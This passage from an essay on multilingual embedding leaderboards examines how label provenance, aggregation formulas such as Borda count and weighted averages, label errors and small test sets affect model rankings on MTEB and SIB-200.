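This procedure saves computing time, but it may favour noisy datasets. A dataset can be hard to predict because it tests something the others don't, or because it has few items and unreliable labels, and the regression provides no way to distinguish these cases.

In an earlier check, Enevoldsen and colleagues ran two small multilingual models on every submitted dataset and looked more closely at those where the scores were near chance, nearly perfect or almost the same for both models. This can catch broken software or scrambled labels, but it is unlikely to catch labels that are wrong in a plausible way, such as a topic chosen by an English speaker that readers of the translation would reject.

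### What it records about texts and labels

Each dataset comes with a standard form that records where its text and labels came from. The text may be found, written for the purpose, translated by people or software, or generated by a language model. The labels may come from experts, other people or a language model, or be "derived" from structure already in the data, such as the section of a website. At least 12 of the 17 clustering datasets have derived labels. The human judgement behind most of the clustering score is therefore an author's or publisher's decision about where to file a text, and nobody measured whether a second person would have made the same one.

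The form has no field for the number of annotators, their agreement or the language they read. SIB-200's entry describes its text as translated by people and localised, but users have to read the free-text description to learn that the labels came from English.

Some entries are also wrong. The STSBenchmark entry describes the dataset's English sentences as machine-translated and verified, although they were in English from the start.

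A language model wrote the questions in the Wikipedia datasets. To check them against human work, Enevoldsen and colleagues ranked models on the German version and on GermanQuAD, a human-written German question-answering dataset. The rankings correlated at 0.93, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 1. They did not check the other languages this way.

### From many units to one ranking

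The leaderboard has to combine V-measures, correlations, accuracies and nDCG scores. The simplest method is to average them, which treats a point of V-measure as equal to a point of accuracy. Datasets on which models' scores vary most then have the most influence on the ranking.

The Borda count, which Enevoldsen and colleagues use for their main ranking, ignores the size of the gaps between scores. On each dataset, a model gets one point for every model it beats. In this invented example, the two methods rank different models first.

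| Model | Clustering | Similarity | Retrieval | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 81 | 45 | 57.3 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| B | 45 | 80 | 60 | 61.7 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| C | 40 | 75 | 40 | 51.7 | 0 |

Model A scores one point higher than Model B on two datasets, but B scores 15 points higher on the third. A therefore wins the Borda count, while B has the higher average and would be the better choice for someone who needs a search engine.

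The Borda count also depends on which other models are on the list. Suppose two more models join, both scoring between A and B on retrieval and below C on the other datasets. A now gets 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 points and B gets 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, so B takes the lead although neither model's scores on the datasets have changed.

The results for the 12 models that Enevoldsen and colleagues tested show the same kind of disagreement. Multilingual-mpnet-base ranked sixth by Borda count, one place above multilingual-e5-small, although its average score was lower (52.0 compared with 55.5). It presumably placed well on many datasets and did very badly on some others.

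The choice of languages can affect the rankings more than the formula does. GritLM-7B came second on the full multilingual benchmark, first on a version for European languages and fifth on a version for languages of India and its neighbours. Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to pretraining, because GritLM-7B builds on a model trained mostly on English. The smaller multilingual-e5-large-instruct, whose base model was trained on 100 languages, came first on both the full benchmark and the Indian version.

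### Fifteen rankings instead of one

Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, tested how much the leaderboard's rankings depend on such choices. They used the scores published on 26 December 2025 and kept only open models that had not trained on the datasets in question.

Of the 1,037 languages on the leaderboard, 798 had only one dataset, so it was impossible to test how their rankings change with the choice of datasets. Most of these datasets test whether a model can match a sentence with its translation. Many of the languages are probably included only because of one collection of Bible translations, which covers 829 languages according to the dataset list maintained by Enevoldsen and colleagues. A score on that collection measures how well a model matches Bible verses, which is little help in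 choosing a model for customer support.

Gjorgjevikj and colleagues studied five languages closely. English had 67 datasets, French 25, German 23, Hindi 19 and Spanish 17. About half of all the datasets on the leaderboard include English.

For each language and type of task, they ranked the models in 15 ways by combining five methods with three sets of weights. The methods are:

- **Weighted sum:** adds up the scores. With equal weights, this is close to the ordinary average.
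- **TOPSIS:** measures how close a model comes to an imaginary one with the best score on every dataset, and how far it is from one with the worst.
- **VIKOR:** balances a model's total shortfall against its shortfall on its single worst dataset.
- **PROMETHEE II, usual form:** compares models in pairs and counts every win fully, however small. With equal weights, it gives the same ranking as a Borda count.
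- **PROMETHEE II, Gaussian form:** does the same but gives more credit for larger wins.

The first set of weights treats all datasets equally. The second, MEREC, gives more weight to datasets whose removal would change the models' results most. The third, CRITIC, gives more weight to datasets on which the models' scores vary widely and that disagree with the other datasets. CRITIC may therefore give more weight to datasets with unreliable labels, since these will also disagree with the rest.

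Gjorgjevikj and colleagues also varied the datasets. They grouped datasets on which the models' scores correlated above 0.9, then picked one at random from each group and ranked the models again. They did this three times. In English similarity, for example, six of the ten datasets fell into one group, so an ordinary average counts much the same evidence six times.

The table shows the models that stayed at or near the top in most of the five languages. The last column lists the languages where Gjorgjevikj and colleagues could test a change of datasets as well as method.

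| Task | Most stable leader | Datasets also varied in |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Hindi |
| Pair classification | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | English |
| Similarity | Octen-Embedding-8B | English |
| Clustering | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | English, French |
| Retrieval | bilingual-embedding-large | English, German, Hindi, Spanish |
| Matching translations | bge-m3 | all five |
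| Reranking | Octen-Embedding-8B (English, French), llama-embed-nemotron-8b (German, Hindi) | none |

The last column covers only 14 of the 45 combinations of nine task types and five languages. The other 31 had either at most one dataset or no two datasets similar enough to swap. A stable ranking in those cases shows only that the 15 formulas agree, which is almost guaranteed when there is only one dataset.

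Gjorgjevikj and colleagues found only one model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, to be robust across tasks in all five languages. It usually ranked in the top ten for six to eight types of task. A top-ten place is a modest standard, and they found much less consistency across tasks when they counted only first places.

The word "robust" also needs some care, because Gjorgjevikj and colleagues list bge-m3 as fully robust at matching French translations but say, when discussing the same results, that no model combined high ranks with stability under both changes. In retrieval, smaller models led, which they attribute partly to excluding models trained on the test datasets. The strongest retrieval models may therefore be missing from the retrieval list.

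They also compared their rankings with MTEB's. For English clustering, the correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.72 depending on the method, while for French it was 0.82 to 0.90. English had only one dataset for multilabel classification (where a text can have several labels), so all 15 methods should rank the models by the same scores there, but the correlation with MTEB's ranking was still only about 0.57. MTEB's ranking must have differed in some way other than the formula, perhaps in the datasets or languages it covered, and this difference may also explain part of the low agreement in English clustering.

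### Why SIB-200 formed its own group

French has four clustering datasets. MasakhaNEWS and two collections of titles, one from school materials and one from academic papers, formed one group. The fourth, SIB-200, did not correlate strongly enough with any of them to be included. Four of the nine English datasets, including SIB-200 and MasakhaNEWS, were not grouped with any other.

SIB-200 stands apart in English too, and copied labels cannot explain that result because the annotators read the sentences in English. Labels copied from English may not suit French readers, which could add to the difference in French, but copying isn't needed to explain why SIB-200 stands apart.

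Noise is another possible explanation. Even if two datasets measure the same ability, their observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the other dataset were perfectly reliable, a reliability of 0.80 for SIB-200 would cap the correlation at 0.89, just under the threshold. In French, however, the groups stayed the same when Gjorgjevikj and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.8. For noise alone to explain that, SIB-200's reliability would have to be below about 0.64, which seems low for a comparison of models with such different abilities.

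A more likely explanation is the texts themselves. Headlines and titles state their subject, whereas a SIB-200 sentence may come from the middle of an article and depend on its context. People can also disagree about which topic a sentence belongs to, as the heart sentence showed. SIB-200 may therefore test a somewhat different skill, or favour models that happen to classify borderline sentences as the lead annotator did. Asking French speakers to relabel a few hundred of the French sentences would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the new labels brought the model ranking closer to the one on MasakhaNEWS, the original labels would be at least partly responsible for the difference.

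SIB-200 also has more influence in the resamples because it is the only dataset in its group. It is one of four French datasets in the full set, but each resample contains one dataset from each of the two groups, so its share rises from a quarter to half. In English, its share rises from one in nine to one in five.

In German, Hindi and Spanish, SIB-200 is the only clustering dataset on the leaderboard. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues found that llama-embed-nemotron-8b ranked first and multilingual-e5-large-instruct second in all three languages. Since the three versions contain the same sentences in translation, with the same labels, this agreement is much weaker confirmation of the ranking than agreement across three independent datasets would be.

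### What wrong labels do to a ranking

Suppose a test has two possible answers, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, and a share e of the gold labels are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the models, a model that is truly right with probability a gets credit in two ways. It can be right where the label is right, or wrong where the label is also wrong:

expected score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

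The expected gap between two models therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong (e = 0.1), true accuracies of 90% and 85% become scores of 82% and 78%, so the gap falls from five points to four and the order stays the same.

Wrong labels shrink the gap between two models less when there are more possible answers, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over k categories, the gap is multiplied by 1 − ek/(k − 1). With the seven topics of SIB-200 and 10% of labels wrong, a five-point gap shrinks to 4.4.

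Random errors still make the gap harder to detect. If they shrink it to four-fifths of its size, a test needs roughly 1.6 times as many items to detect it with the same confidence.

Errors that favour one model are much more harmful. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that SIB-200's English labels may favour English or models trained on translated text, and may encourage developers to train on more English and translated text. In an invented example of how this could reverse a ranking, speakers of some language would accept the labels on 180 of 200 sentence pairs. The labels on the other 20 follow English usage, and speakers would reverse them. Two models are tested, one trained mostly on native text and the other mostly on translated English.

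| | Native-text model | Translated-text model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 180 accepted labels | 160 | 154 |
| Matches on the 20 English-usage labels | 4 | 18 |
| Benchmark score | 82% | 86% |
| Score if speakers had labelled every pair | 88% | 78% |

In this example, the benchmark ranks the worse model first by four points. The better model's lead would disappear if about 5% of labels followed English usage. Adding more pairs with the same kind of labels would make the wrong result look more certain. Dropping datasets with low agreement, as El Assadi and colleagues propose, would not help either, because annotators who all read the English text can agree perfectly on such labels.

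No one knows how often this happens on the real leaderboard, because finding out would require labels from speakers who read the text in each language.

### Small test sets

A small test set can produce an unreliable ranking even if all its labels are correct. The standard error of an accuracy p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 items and 80% accuracy, it is 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%.

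Two models that answer the same items can be compared more precisely, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose exactly one of the models is right on 20 of the 200 items. The leader must be right on at least 15 of those 20 to pass the usual significance test, which means a lead of five points. A lead of two points means a split of 12 to 8, which could easily happen by chance.

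Some datasets on the leaderboard are smaller than this. One Bulgarian test has 182 items, a Punjabi one has 157, and a news test in Siswati, a language of Eswatini and South Africa, has 80. MTEB runs classification tests ten times with different training samples but the same test items, so the repeats don't reduce this kind of error.

Each item in the Siswati test is worth 1.25 points, and the standard error at 80% accuracy is 4.5 points. In early 2025, the two best models on the multilingual benchmark averaged 63.2 and 60.9. That 2.3-point gap would be less than two items in Siswati. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), which is about as small as the 2025 leader, averages 67.7. Its 4.5-point lead over that model would be fewer than four items in Siswati, or about one standard error. Leading models would have to be much further apart than they usually are for this test to rank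 them reliably.

The overall average is far more precise than the score on a single dataset. If each of 132 datasets had an independent error of 3 points, the average would have an error of about 0.3. A gap of 2.3 points between two models' averages would then be well beyond sampling error, though it wouldn't show which model is better in a particular language such as Siswati.

### Which comparisons are safer

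As with MIRACL's relevance labels, comparing models within a language is safer than comparing one model's scores across languages, because models tested in the same language have the same items and labels. Label errors unrelated to the models then change their order only by chance.

The same label errors can also distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model is truly right 90% of the time in both Spanish and Hindi on a test with two possible answers. If all the Spanish labels are correct and 10% of the Hindi ones are wrong, it scores 90% in Spanish and 82% in Hindi, so it appears eight points weaker in Hindi when it is equally accurate in both. The size of a model's lead isn't comparable either, since a true five-point lead in both languages would appear as five points in Spanish and four in Hindi.

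Parallel datasets use the same items in every language, but the quality of the translations still varies. A new translation can change the order of models with similar scores, as happened with the Burmese tests in SEA-BED.

*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) gives some evidence that rankings are steadier than scores. It rewrites test texts, for example by paraphrasing or summarising them. On STSBenchmark, rewriting lowered the average score of multilingual models from 85.5 to 77.8 in English and from 83.7 to 77.6 in German. But when the researchers repeated the same kind of rewriting on multilingual data, Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings was 0.92 to 0.96, so only 2% to 4% of model pairs changed order. These figures compare rankings on different rewritten versions, and the ranking on the original texts may have differed more.

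Comparisons within a language can still mislead when a test is small or its labels favour one kind of model. A second dataset that native speakers labelled in their own language can help reveal such a bias. For French clustering, users can check whether a model that leads on SIB-200 also does well on MasakhaNEWS, whose annotators read the French articles. The leaderboard has no second clustering dataset for German, Hindi or Spanish.
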